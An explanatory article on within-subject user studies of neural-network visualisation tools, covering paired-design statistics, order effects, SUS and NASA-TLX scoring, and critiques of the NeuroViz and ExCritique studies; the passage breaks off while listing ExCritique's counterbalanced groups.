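# Within-subject user studies that compare tools for visualising and interpreting neural networks

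## What these studies compare, and the terms they use

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, which mean little when read directly. Researchers build visualisation tools that show part of what happens inside the network. To find out whether a new tool helps, they often run a user study, in which people try the new tool and other tools, and the researchers compare what those people say, find or learn. In a within-subject study, the same people use every tool.

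The term "visualisation tool" covers quite different things. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) describes and tests a browser program of the same name, which draws a small network as a diagram with a labelled node for each neuron and a line for each weight. During training, green pulses run from input to output as the network computes an answer, and red pulses carry the error back. Each weight changes on screen only after the error signal has reached its neuron. A feature dashboard covers only a single pattern of activity inside a network. It typically shows the texts or images that activate the pattern most strongly, so that a person can guess what the pattern responds to.

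Other tools work on the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, rather than on the network's internals. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small model writes an average of over 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on mathematical questions. Their system uses a second language model to cut the text into labelled phases and summarise them, then draws the result as either a layout of boxes or a timeline. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the text reflects the network's computation, so a person could follow the text perfectly and still be wrong about the network.

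A study comparing such tools can measure which one people prefer, which one they find easier, or which one leaves them with a more correct understanding. These may be different tools, since people might like an animation that gives many of them the wrong idea of how training works. Some sets of tools also rule out some of these measures. Brooke, in *SUS*, separates effectiveness (whether people reach their goals), efficiency (the resources they use) and satisfaction, and argues that only satisfaction compares easily across systems built for different purposes. For example, Netron draws a finished network's architecture as a static graph, while GAN Lab shows how a pair of competing networks learns to generate data. A quiz that is fair to both would be hard to write, so a study that includes both will tend to rely on people's opinions.

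### Two designs and their precision

Each tool or interface being compared is called a condition. In a within-subject design, every participant uses every condition, so researchers can compare the same person's results across conditions. In a between-subject design, each participant uses only one condition, and researchers compare results between groups.

The attraction of the within-subject design is mostly statistical. Suppose that n people score two tools, and that scores on either tool have standard deviation σ. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, starts from a standard identity: the variance of a difference equals the two variances added together, minus twice their covariance. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores, the covariance is ρσ². One person's difference then has variance 2σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ), and averaging over n people divides that by n:

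Within-subject, n people using both tools: variance of the mean difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With two separate groups nobody contributes a pair of scores, and the covariance term drops out:

Between-subject, two groups of n: variance of the mean difference = 2σ²/n

If σ = 15, ρ = 0.5 and n = 30, the variance of the observed difference in a within-subject study is 2 × 225 × 0.5 / 30 = 7.5. The standard error is then 2.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval reaches about 5.6 points either side of the observed difference. A between-subject study, which needs 60 people rather than 30, has a variance of 2 × 225 / 30 = 15, a standard error of 3.9 points and an interval that reaches about 7.8 points either side. A true difference of 7 points would probably be detected in the first study and could easily go undetected in the second. A σ of 15 is realistic, because the standard deviations that Sharma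 and Rawassizadeh report for their seven tools on the usability questionnaire described below average just under 15.

All of the extra gain, beyond getting two scores from each person, comes from the correlation ρ. Some people give every tool high scores and others give every tool low scores, and subtracting a person's score on one tool from their score on the other removes the effect of that habit. *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* (Lakens, 2016) simulates two sets of IQ scores with means of 100 and 106 and a standard deviation of 15. When the two sets are uncorrelated, the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of about 21. When the correlation is 0.7, that standard deviation falls below 12. The effect size for paired data, d_z, is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so it rises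 from about 0.28 to about 0.52 for the same six-point difference in means.

Lakens adds that negative correlations, which would reduce the advantage of a within-subject design, are rare in psychology. Ratings of rival tools might be a partial exception. Someone who loves animation may rate a static diagram lower because it does not move, and enough people like that would bring ρ closer to zero. Lakens recommends that researchers report the correlation, which is good advice because readers cannot work out how precise the comparison was from the two standard deviations alone.

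List thinks experimenters underuse a second advantage of within-subject designs. Paired scores show how the difference varies from person to person, while separate groups show only two averages. In his example, six sports-card dealers quote women $10 more than men on average, but three quote women more, two make no distinction and one quotes women less. Similarly, an average gap of three points between two visualisation tools could mean that everyone slightly prefers the same tool, or that some participants strongly prefer one and the rest prefer the other. One pair of scores per person is noisy evidence for telling these cases apart, but plotting the individual differences takes little effort.

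### What the precision costs

List names three assumptions that a within-subject comparison needs and a between-subject one does not: everyone stays to the end, outcomes do not drift with time, and the effect of a condition does not depend on the conditions before or after it. The first usually holds in a single session of under an hour. The other two fail when there are order effects, meaning any change in a result caused by when a person used a tool.

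Practice raises scores on later tools. For example, a participant who learns from the first tool that line thickness represents weight reads the second tool's diagram faster. Fatigue lowers later scores, since someone on the seventh tool, half an hour or more into the session, may open two panels and stop. Both effects depend on a tool's position in the session, regardless of which tools came before it.

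Carryover is the effect of using one tool on how a person performs with, or rates, the next. A student who has just watched errors travel backwards in NeuroViz can answer a question about backward passes while using Netron, even though Netron doesn't show them, so the answer raises Netron's score. Contrast is carryover in ratings. The same static graph looks bare right after an animation, but might have looked tidy right after 15,000 tokens of raw text.

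Contrast can change ratings a lot. List describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman's lie that would cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. 36% of people who saw only the $250 version called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both. Whether this shift counts as an error depends on the research question. A student choosing between tools will probably look at several, so ratings made by comparing tools are the relevant ones. A student whose lecturer assigns a single tool isn't comparing it with others, so a between-subject study is closer to that situation. But ratings from separate groups have their own weakness, since each person must use their own standard of what a good tool is.

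Researchers usually guard against order effects by varying the order in which participants use the tools. They either draw a random order for each participant or counterbalance, which means assigning orders so that each tool appears equally often in each position. Random orders balance the positions only on average, so in a small study one tool may come first rather more often than another. A balanced Latin square is a form of counterbalancing that also makes each tool follow every other tool equally often.

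An example with invented numbers shows why studies vary the order of the tools. Participants score 70 points on a quiz with tool A and 60 with tool B, so the true difference is 10. Practice adds 4 points to the score for whichever tool they use second. If half the participants start with A and half with B, each tool's average rises by 2 and the difference stays at 10. There would also be carryover if participants who used A first learned something worth 8 further points on B, while those who used B first learned nothing that helped with A.

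| Order | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 70 | 60 + 4 + 8 = 72 |
| B, then A | 70 + 4 = 74 | 60 |
| Average | 72 | 66 |

The measured difference is 6, even though the orders are perfectly balanced. In general the bias is half the gap between the two carryovers, here (0 − 8)/2 = −4. It disappears only if each tool helps or harms results with the other by the same amount, which there is no particular reason to expect. The tool that participants learn more from is the one most likely to improve their results with the other, so carryover of knowledge tends to shrink the difference the study is meant to measure, while contrast in ratings can enlarge it.

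Balanced orders do make the problem visible. List suggests comparing each condition's results by position. In the table, A gains 4 points from going second and B gains 12, a difference that a practice effect common to both tools cannot produce. A researcher who sees this can use only the data from the first tool each person used, which amounts to a between-subject study free of carryover. With 30 participants, this leaves two groups of 15 and, with the σ and ρ used above, raises the variance from 7.5 to 30. Drug trials use a washout period long enough for the first treatment to fade, and List reports that economists have left gaps of anything from hours to months. A gap would help with fatigue but would do much less to remove what participants had learned from the first tool, such as how backpropagation works.

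Participants can also often guess which tool the researchers built, particularly if one of the tools looks unfinished, and they may favour the researchers' tool to please them. List counts this wish to please the experimenter among the main sources of carryover. Changing the order in which participants use the tools does not reduce it.

### What researchers measure

Ratings are the most common measure, because a questionnaire works for any tool. Participants score each tool for usability, effort or trust, or rank the tools by preference. Logged behaviour is what the software records while participants work, such as time spent, panels opened and settings changed. It does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it is ambiguous, since a participant who spends ten minutes on one screen may be absorbed or confused.

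Counted findings are the separate observations a participant makes about the network. Researchers usually collect them by think-aloud, in which participants say what they are doing and thinking while they work. Someone must then decide what counts as one finding and whether it is true. Scored answers come from performance-based tasks, which have results that researchers can mark. Examples include taking a quiz, predicting what the network will do, and reaching a target. Scored answers are the most direct evidence of understanding, provided the questions do not suit one tool better than another. Open-ended exploration, in which participants use a tool as they like with no set question, produces no scored answers, so studies based on it rely mainly on ratings.

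Two rating questionnaires recur. The System Usability Scale, or SUS, which Brooke devised at the computer company DEC in the 1980s, consists of ten statements that a person marks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements praise the system and the even-numbered ones criticise it, an arrangement he chose so that people would have to read each one. To score it, subtract 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtract each even-numbered answer from 5, add up the results and multiply by 2.5. One participant's answers might run like this:

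| Statement, in brief | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 4 | 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 3 | 2 |
| 9. Felt confident | 3 | 2 |
| 10. Much to learn first | 2 | 3 |

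The points come to 29, and 29 × 2.5 = 72.5. Brooke admits that the multiplication was marketing, because managers at DEC understood a scale from 0 to 100 more readily than one from 10 to 50. Unfortunately, it leads people to read the scores as percentages. The figure of 68 that many studies cite is not a pass mark but the average that the usability researcher Jeff Sauro found in more than 5,000 responses. A tool scoring 68 is therefore near the middle of the products people have tested, and one scoring 72.5 is a little above it. Those products were not mainly tools for looking inside neural networks. In a within-subject study, the difference between the scores the same people gave each tool is more informative than how far any one score is from 68.

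SUS scores correlate only modestly with how well people perform, as Brooke also notes. He reports Sauro's finding that people who had seen a system for five or six seconds gave it about the same score as people who had used it for an extended period, which is a concern for studies with short sessions. A high SUS score is decent evidence that participants found a tool pleasant to use, but weak evidence that they learned anything from it.

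The other questionnaire, NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), measures how demanding a task felt. It has six subscales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the procedure from NASA's manual, the participant first rates each subscale from 0 to 100, where a high performance rating means poor performance. The participant then goes through all 15 pairs of subscales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. To calculate the weighted score, researchers multiply each rating by its weight, add the products and divide by 15. The unweighted or "raw" score is the average of the six ratings.

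Suppose a participant traces a network's errors and then rates mental demand at 70, physical demand at 5, time pressure at 30, performance at 40, effort at 60 and frustration at 50. The pairwise comparisons give weights of 5, 0, 2, 3, 4 and 1, in the same order. The weighted score is 820/15, or 54.7, and the raw score is 255/6, or 42.5. Most of the gap comes from physical demand, which is minimal for someone sitting at a screen but still gets a sixth of the weight in the raw score.

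Researchers often skip the weighting to save time, as *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) observes, and the saving is considerable when a study compares several tools. The manual allows one set of weights for versions of the same task but calls for a new set for a distinctly different one, so a participant using three very different tools could have to make 45 paired choices. Skipping the weighting seems to lose little, as Hart's *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) found 29 studies that compared weighted and raw scores, and the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same.

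Dropping subscales is riskier. Hart, who helped to create the index, wants researchers to validate an altered version before they rely on it, and complains that results are hard to pool when altered versions keep the old name. Sharma and Rawassizadeh, for example, average four of the six subscales on a scale from 1 to 5. Their scores can be compared across the tools in their study, because every tool was rated on the same shortened form, but not with TLX scores from other studies. Hart also warns that a very different experience immediately beforehand can shift a TLX rating. This contrast effect can arise in within-subject studies, where participants fill in the questionnaire for one tool after another.

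## NeuroViz: seven tools explored freely in random order

In their May 2026 study, Sharma and Rawassizadeh had 31 people each try NeuroViz and six established tools. They expected that animating the forward pass, backward pass and weight updates in sync would make a tool seem more usable, trustworthy and easier to interpret.

The study compared NeuroViz with Netron, GAN Lab, TensorFlow Playground, CNN Explainer, LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer. TensorFlow Playground trains a small feedforward network, in which signals run one way from input to output, on toy data in the browser. NeuroViz shows the same kind of network. CNN Explainer goes through the calculations of a trained image-recognition network. LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer show how a trained language model turns text into a prediction.

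### The session

The participants were graduate students in computer science and data science who had already studied neural networks. About half described their experience with machine learning as intermediate, 39% as advanced and 10% as basic. 61% had used a visualisation tool for neural networks before. Sharma and Rawassizadeh say training is hardest for newcomers to interpret, but these participants were not newcomers. One participant said a newcomer might not understand what NeuroViz was showing.

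Each student joined a video call and opened the tools in a browser on their own computer. They used all seven in a random order, which only roughly balances the tools' positions across 31 people. They spent five to seven minutes on each tool, or 35 to 49 minutes in total. The researchers set no tasks, but encouraged participants to use each tool in whatever way would best help them understand the model and its training. Participants received a single questionnaire after the seventh tool.

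Sharma and Rawassizadeh chose free exploration because they wanted to know how well each tool supports natural exploration and helps people build intuition. They thought narrowly defined tasks would measure something else. This aim is reasonable, since a student who opens TensorFlow Playground at home has no set tasks. Free exploration also avoids the need to find one task that suits both Netron and GAN Lab. However, the procedure could not show whether the intuitions people built were correct. The researchers leave measuring learning to future work.

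In the questionnaire, participants completed a SUS form for every tool, the four workload ratings described earlier and five trust ratings. The trust ratings covered whether participants could rely on the tool's outputs, use them to support decisions, predict its behaviour, feel confident that its results were accurate and understand what it was doing. Participants also ranked five of the tools and answered open questions.

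### Ratings and rankings

NeuroViz had the best average on all three scales. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Tool | SUS (0–100) | Trust (1–5) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 80.97 (12.99) | 4.20 (0.65) | 1.68 (0.65) |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.82 (13.53) | 3.93 (0.58) | 1.75 (0.79) |
| LLM Visualization | 67.18 (8.82) | 3.85 (0.36) | 2.11 (0.41) |
| Transformer Explainer | 66.85 (7.98) | 3.89 (0.37) | 2.15 (0.47) |
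| CNN Explainer | 65.48 (19.13) | 3.94 (0.81) | 2.27 (0.94) |
| GAN Lab | 64.92 (17.92) | 3.82 (0.78) | 2.19 (0.81) |
| Netron | 59.76 (23.11) | 3.63 (0.76) | 2.38 (0.86) |

Sharma and Rawassizadeh describe NeuroViz's usability as "excellent", their label for SUS scores above 80.3. With 31 participants, the 95% confidence interval around NeuroViz's mean score of 80.97 runs from about 76 to 86, so another sample could easily have scored below that threshold. The 21-point gap between NeuroViz and Netron is far larger than this uncertainty, but the 3-point gap between NeuroViz and TensorFlow Playground is not.

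The rankings were closer. Thirty participants ranked five tools from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on four questions, and TensorFlow Playground came first on two.

| Tool | Overall | Usefulness | Clarity | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 2.27 | 2.23 | 2.47 | 2.57 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 2.40 | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.23 |
| CNN Explainer | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.50 |
| GAN Lab | 2.90 | 2.93 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
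| Netron | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 3.77 |

NeuroViz's average lead on usefulness is 0.07 places, or two places in total across 30 participants. If two participants had each ranked it one place lower, it would have tied with TensorFlow Playground. Its overall lead is four places in total. Sharma and Rawassizadeh report no significance test for the rankings. If every participant had ranked all five tools from 1 to 5, the averages for each question would add up to 15. They add up to about 14, so some participants must have given two tools the same place or left one out.

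Whether NeuroViz is the most trusted tool depends on the measure. It has the highest average on the five-item trust scale but comes third for trustworthiness in the rankings, behind TensorFlow Playground and CNN Explainer. The wording may explain the difference, because the scale is about relying on the tool and the ranking is about its explanations.

In the open answers, 12 participants named TensorFlow Playground as the most effective tool and 10 named NeuroViz, while 16 named Netron as the least effective. As a tool for regular use, NeuroViz was mentioned 10 times, TensorFlow Playground 9 times and CNN Explainer 8 times. Of the 26 participants who gave a clear answer on whether the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them, 19 (73%) said yes. They had used all the tools by then and the question was about the tools in general, so the 73% is not evidence for NeuroViz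 in particular.

### How the tests work

Sharma and Rawassizadeh first ran a Friedman test on each scale, to check whether the seven tools differed at all. The test uses only the order in which each person scored the tools. It converts each participant's scores into ranks and adds up the ranks for each tool. If people's scores had nothing to do with the tools, the rank totals would come out roughly equal. With n people, k tools and rank totals R, the statistic is:

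χ² = 12/(nk(k + 1)) × (sum of the squared R) − 3n(k + 1)

Suppose four people rank three tools, giving 3 to the best, and the totals come to 11, 8 and 5. The squares of the totals add up to 210, so χ² = 12/48 × 210 − 48 = 4.5. Kendall's W measures agreement and is χ² divided by its largest possible value, n(k − 1), which here gives 4.5/8 = 0.56. W is 1 when everyone ranks the tools identically and 0 when the totals are equal.

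For the SUS scores of the seven tools, χ² was 33.996. Random ranks would produce a value above 12.6 only one time in twenty, so the tools clearly differ. But W is low, at 33.996/(31 × 6) = 0.183. The average correlation between two participants' rankings is (nW − 1)/(n − 1), or about 0.16. It is about 0.12 for workload, where W is 0.151, and about 0.04 for trust, where W is 0.074 and the test only just reaches significance (p = .032). Knowing how one student ranked the tools by trust therefore barely helps predict how another ranked them, and the averages are a poor guide to which tool a particular student will like.

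The researchers then compared NeuroViz with each of the other tools using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because a Friedman test does not show which tools differ. For each pair of tools, the Wilcoxon test subtracts each participant's score for the other tool from their score for NeuroViz, drops any differences of zero and ranks the rest by size, ignoring the sign. It then separately adds up the ranks of the differences favouring each tool. If the two tools are equally good, the two sums should be similar.

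In the comparison of NeuroViz and Netron on SUS, the smaller rank sum was 47. The published effect size implies that 28 of the 31 participants scored the two tools differently. The ranks from 1 to 28 add up to 406, so the ranks of the differences in NeuroViz's favour add up to 359. The effect size is the rank-biserial correlation, which is the difference between the two sums divided by their total: (359 − 47)/406 = 0.77. In the comparison with TensorFlow Playground, the sums were 220 and 158, so the effect size was only 0.16.

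This effect size leaves out ties, so it can exaggerate a tool's advantage. On workload, NeuroViz's effect size against CNN Explainer is 0.66, and Sharma and Rawassizadeh call anything above 0.5 large. Going by the figures, nine participants rated the two tools as equally demanding, but the 0.66 excludes them.

### A correction made twice

If six independent tests each use a threshold of .05 and there are no real differences, the risk of at least one false positive is about 26%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this risk at or below 5%. A researcher can divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, so that each p-value must fall below .05/6 = .0083, or, equivalently, multiply each p-value by six and keep the threshold at .05.

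Sharma and Rawassizadeh corrected for multiple comparisons twice. Their adjusted p-values are already six times the raw ones, yet they compare them with .0083 instead of .05. For CNN Explainer on SUS, the raw p-value is .0016 and the adjusted one is .0098. They report that this narrowly misses the corrected threshold, but it should be compared with .05, and it is well below that. In effect, each raw p-value had to fall below .0014 to count as significant.

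These are the raw p-values for NeuroViz against each rival. With one correction, a value below .0083 is significant.

| Rival | SUS | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netron | .0004 | .0018 | .0008 |
| TensorFlow Playground | .455 | .725 | .054 |
| CNN Explainer | .0016 | .0066 | .073 |
| GAN Lab | .0001 | .0037 | .016 |
| LLM Visualization | .0004 | .0050 | .039 |
| Transformer Explainer | .0003 | .0072 | .051 |

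The mistake led the researchers to understate their own tool's advantage on SUS and workload. NeuroViz beats five of the six other tools on SUS, where the researchers count four. It also beats five on workload, where they count none and suggest that a larger sample might confirm the differences. On trust, it still beats only Netron.

The workload results are still the weaker set. It would be reasonable to treat all 18 comparisons as one family, which would lower the significance threshold to .05/18 = .0028. All five SUS results would remain significant, but the only significant workload result would be the difference from Netron.

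Neither approach shows a difference between NeuroViz and TensorFlow Playground. Sharma and Rawassizadeh say that NeuroViz "matched" TensorFlow Playground, a stronger claim than their data support. They don't report the correlation between people's scores on the two tools, which Lakens asks researchers to publish. If the correlation was 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference in SUS runs from about −2 to 8 points, so NeuroViz could be slightly worse or a good deal better.

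### Two tools from a separate phase

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of its data collection and does not reconcile them. According to the description of the procedure, every participant used all seven tools in a single session and then filled in the questionnaire. According to the limitations, the researchers collected data on LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer in a separate phase, which is why the rankings leave those two tools out.

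Scores for the same two tools vary much less than scores for the other five. Their standard deviations on SUS are 8.82 and 7.98, while the others range from 12.99 to 23.11. On trust, their standard deviations are 0.36 and 0.37, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for the rest, and workload shows the same pattern. Sharma and Rawassizadeh do not explain the difference.

The conflict matters for the design, whatever its cause. If participants rated two of the tools on another occasion, the random order did not cover all seven, and any change between the occasions could affect the comparison with those two. The Friedman tests also need every participant's scores on all seven tools. The safest analysis excludes both tools. NeuroViz then beats three of its four remaining rivals on SUS and on workload, but only Netron on trust, and using a threshold of .05/4 = .0125 changes none of these results. The published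 averages are not enough to recalculate the Friedman tests.

### Different networks as well as different interfaces

If students find NeuroViz easier to use than GAN Lab, the difference could come from the interface or from the subject, because a pair of competing networks is harder to understand than a single feedforward one. Each tool in the study comes with its own kind of network, so the ratings mix the two effects, a problem called confounding. Using the same participants for every tool removes differences between people but does not solve this problem. More participants would make the estimate of the difference more precise but leave its cause unclear.

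Subject matter does seem to have affected the answers. Six participants named GAN Lab as the least effective tool, mainly because they struggled to understand how the two networks train against each other, though they found it engaging. Those complaints are at least partly about the topic, so a better interface might not have helped much. By contrast, all of the participants had studied the forward passes and backpropagation that NeuroViz displays.

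The instructions add to the problem because the researchers encouraged people to explore in ways that would help them understand the model and its training, but only NeuroViz, TensorFlow Playground and GAN Lab train a network while the user watches. Netron suits an engineer who wants to check the layers of a model file, and a low score from students trying to understand training is weak evidence of how well it does that.

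TensorFlow Playground is the fairest comparison because it is the only other tool in the study that shows the same kind of network in training. The two tools did not differ reliably on any of the three scales. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pulses, because NeuroViz also writes out an equation for each neuron and accepts a user's own data. Seven participants gave custom data and the view of the full training cycle as reasons to keep using NeuroViz. Participants praised TensorFlow Playground's polish, and one said that a more polished NeuroViz would probably be at the top of their list.

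These students rated NeuroViz as a whole above most of the other tools, but the study does not show that synchronised animation is the reason. A direct test of the researchers' idea would compare NeuroViz with a version that updates the weights without the synchronised pulses. The network, data and layout would stay the same, so any difference in ratings could only come from the animation.

### Seven minutes without a task

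Sharma and Rawassizadeh acknowledge that five to seven minutes may be too short for complex tools and may disadvantage those with a steep learning curve. LLM Visualization, for instance, is a three-dimensional walkthrough of tokenisation, embeddings, self-attention and the model's successive layers. Someone with seven minutes might spend most of them learning to navigate it. A longer session could raise its score, or reveal problems in tools that make a good first impression.

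Short, free sessions also make the workload ratings hard to interpret. The two researchers take NeuroViz's low workload, together with a score of 4.35 out of 5 for how well people felt they had accomplished the task, as a sign that the tool reduces effort without sacrificing depth. But participants had no set task, and nobody measured depth. A tool can feel easy because it explains things well or because the user never tried anything difficult with it. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, describe research in which people cope with high demands by changing their goals, among other strategies. Participants exploring freely can do the same. A student who finds GAN Lab baffling can click around for five minutes and truthfully report little effort, which they could not do if they had to answer a question about it.

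The shortened workload questionnaire is a lesser problem because every tool was rated with the same one, but the average of its four subscales may no longer measure workload. Using only some of the subscales is not unusual. Babaei and colleagues found that six of the 75 papers they examined from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, compared workload this way.

### Rating seven tools from memory

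When participants began the questionnaire, they had last used their first tool at least half an hour earlier and had tried six others since. They had to give each tool 20 ratings across the SUS, workload, accomplishment and trust items, or 140 in all, not counting the rankings and open questions. For the SUS, they rated how inconsistent each tool was and how well its functions fitted together, details they could easily attribute to the wrong tool.

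*Validity of Three Discount Methods for Measuring Perceived Usability* lists both simple decay and interference, in which other memories get in the way, as possible sources of error and bias in ratings from memory. Over half an hour, participants seem more likely to have confused the seven tools than to have forgotten them. Confusion would tend to pull the scores of similar tools together. People might also fill gaps in their memory with their overall impression, and so give a tool they liked good scores for usability, workload and trust alike. NeuroViz leads on all three scales, which could reflect either a real all-round advantage or a general liking for it.

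The order of the forms can also matter. Linek (2017), in *Order Effects in Usability Questionnaires*, asked 96 users of a German economics library to rate its homepage and three of its online services from memory, using the SUS. Half rated the homepage first and half rated it last. The library's publishing portal scored 83.00 among people who had already rated the homepage and 68.67 among those who had not. Linek thinks the homepage reminded people of the library's good reputation, which raised their ratings of a service they didn't strongly associate with it. Only 15 people in each group knew the portal well enough to rate it, and the other three scores differed by about four points or less between the groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a 14-point difference is two-thirds of the gap between NeuroViz and Netron.

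Sharma and Rawassizadeh randomised the order in which people used the tools but do not report whether they also varied the order of the forms. If every participant rated the tools in the same sequence, the random order of use would not cancel an effect like the one Linek found.

Asking for ratings straight after each tool would largely solve the memory problem, but people would have nothing to compare their first tool with, and they would learn from the first form what to look for in the next tool. With a questionnaire at the end, everyone has used all seven tools before judging any of them, which is necessary for ranking them. A sensible compromise is to collect the SUS and workload ratings after each tool and leave the rankings to the end.

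### Favouring the researchers' own tool

The two people who designed and ran this comparison also built one of the tools, and there is good evidence that participants can favour a researcher's own product by a wide margin.

In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed each participant the same video clip on two identical phones and said that one phone used her new video player. Of the 200 participants, 103 preferred the clip on that phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 in favour of the interviewer's player. The bias was largest, at 5 to 1, when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator.

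Half of the 200 were students at an elite scientific graduate institute, and they are the closest match to the NeuroViz participants. They knew technology well and had a similar social status to the interviewers, who were also graduate students. They favoured the interviewer's phone by 2.3 to 1 when the interviewer was foreign and by 1.7 to 1 when she was local. The second result could be chance (p = .10), but across both conditions the students chose the interviewer's phone 49 times and the other phone 25 times.

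People comparing identical clips have no difference in quality to guide them, so bias can easily affect their choice. A clear difference in quality limits the bias but doesn't remove it. In a second experiment, the researchers made one clip visibly worse. When the interviewer claimed neither clip as hers, 1 of 50 students preferred the worse one. When she said the worse clip was running on her player, 10 of 50 preferred it, although 38 still chose the better one.

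Many participants who preferred the interviewer's clip gave detailed reasons, such as smoother colours or a better frame rate. Dell and colleagues conclude that these people seem to have believed what they said and were not being polite. This weakens one of the usual checks on ratings, seeing whether participants can explain them. When students in the NeuroViz study praise the tool's clarity, their comments may be accurate, but they are not independent evidence that the ratings are free of bias.

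Sharma and Rawassizadeh do not report whether participants knew who had built each tool. Participants could easily have guessed, because TensorFlow Playground is a well-known Google tool, while NeuroViz was new, looked less finished and was reached through a link the researchers had shared.

However, more people named TensorFlow Playground as the most effective tool, and several criticised NeuroViz's layout, so the results do not suggest that participants praised NeuroViz indiscriminately. Familiarity may also have raised TensorFlow Playground's score, since some participants had probably used it before, and Linek cites work by Lah and Lewis in which people with more experience of a piece of software gave it higher SUS scores. The preferences in Bangalore cannot be converted into SUS points, but a bias of this kind would have to be enormous to explain NeuroViz's 21-point gap with Netron,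 while a modest one could explain its 3-point gap with TensorFlow Playground.

Later work suggests that people's beliefs about a system affect more than their politeness. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews earlier user studies and concludes that a system's description can act as a placebo when people judge its usability. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024), participants who believed they were testing a research-based keyboard rated it higher and typed better with it. Replacing questionnaires with scored tasks would therefore not entirely remove the problem.

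Telling people to expect little may not remove it either. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), participants responded faster and did better with a sham AI system even after being told it would make them perform poorly. Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from the product as much as possible. For NeuroViz, that would mean having someone outside the project run the calls and introduce all seven tools in the same neutral words, with no names or university logos on any of them.

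## ExCritique: two interfaces with order and dataset swapped between participants

Participants in the NeuroViz study had no set task, and most of the tools they compared showed different kinds of network. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, November 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which 16 people did the same timed task with two interfaces that contained the same kinds of information.

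Participants checked explanations from a vision-language model that had answered multiple-choice questions about pictures and then explained each answer. Like the reasoning text in ReTrace, these explanations may not reflect what the network computed, and they can also be plainly wrong about the picture. Developers with thousands of explanations to check tend to rely on automatic scores. Hossain and colleagues wanted to help them judge both the explanations and the scores.

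Each explanation had three scores from 0 to 1. Visual Fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the picture that another model verifies against the picture. Concept Attribution is the share of the relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions. Contrastiveness is the support for the model's answer divided by the total support for all the answer options. Software estimates the support for each option from the explanation's text, with every mention of the options hidden.

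These scores can be misleading. For one picture of a cow and a sheep, the model predicted that the animals' relationship was symbiotic, but the correct answer was competitive. Its explanation scored 0.915 for supporting symbiosis and 0.995 for supporting competition, so Contrastiveness was 0.915/(0.915 + 0.995) = 0.48. Concept Attribution was a perfect 1 because the explanation mentioned both animals. A participant could have reported either the bad explanation or the undeserved 1 as an issue.

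### One task, two interfaces

ExCritique draws each example as a point on a map, with similar examples close together, and shows how the three scores are distributed. Users can filter the map by score range, show only wrong answers, or apply presets such as "Weak across all scores". The baseline is laid out like a spreadsheet. It also shows the score distributions, and users can sort and open examples but not filter them. To look for examples with high Contrastiveness and low Concept Attribution, one participant needed two clicks in ExCritique and a lot of scrolling in the baseline.

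Since the information is the same, neither interface had an easier subject. But ExCritique adds several features at once, so the study can't show which made a difference. Participants praised the filters, while some found the map cluttered.

The 16 participants were 12 PhD students, two research scientists from industry, a postdoctoral researcher and an undergraduate, all with experience of developing or evaluating machine learning models. Each joined a moderated remote session of 60 to 75 minutes. The moderator explained the scores, demonstrated the first interface for about five minutes and let the participant try it. The participant then had ten minutes to find as many problems as possible with the explanations or the scores, while thinking aloud.

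Participants filled in the SUS, NASA-TLX and five other ratings immediately after using each interface, so they never had to rate one from memory. The interfaces had neutral labels, which partly guarded against bias towards the researchers' tool, although participants could probably guess which one was new.

### Why the study needed two datasets

Hossain and colleagues used two sets of questions, A-OKVQA and MMStar, and showed each participant a different set with each interface, because a participant who saw the same explanations twice could report the same problems again. This prevents participants from relying on their memory of particular examples, but they can still use what they learned about the scores with the first interface.

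The second dataset brings a risk of its own, because one set may contain more flawed explanations than the other. If everyone had used ExCritique with A-OKVQA, a higher count for ExCritique might only have meant that A-OKVQA had more problems to find. The researchers counterbalanced both the order of the interfaces and the dataset that went with each. Two orders and two dataset assignments make four groups:

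| Group | First ten minutes | Second ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ExCritique, A-OKVQA | Baseline, MMStar |
| 2 | Baseline, A-OKVQA | ExCritique, MMStar |
| 3 | ExCritique, MMStar | Baseline, A-OKVQA |
| 4 | Baseline, MMStar | ExCritique, A-OKVQA |

Equal groups would have four people each, but the researchers do not report the sizes.

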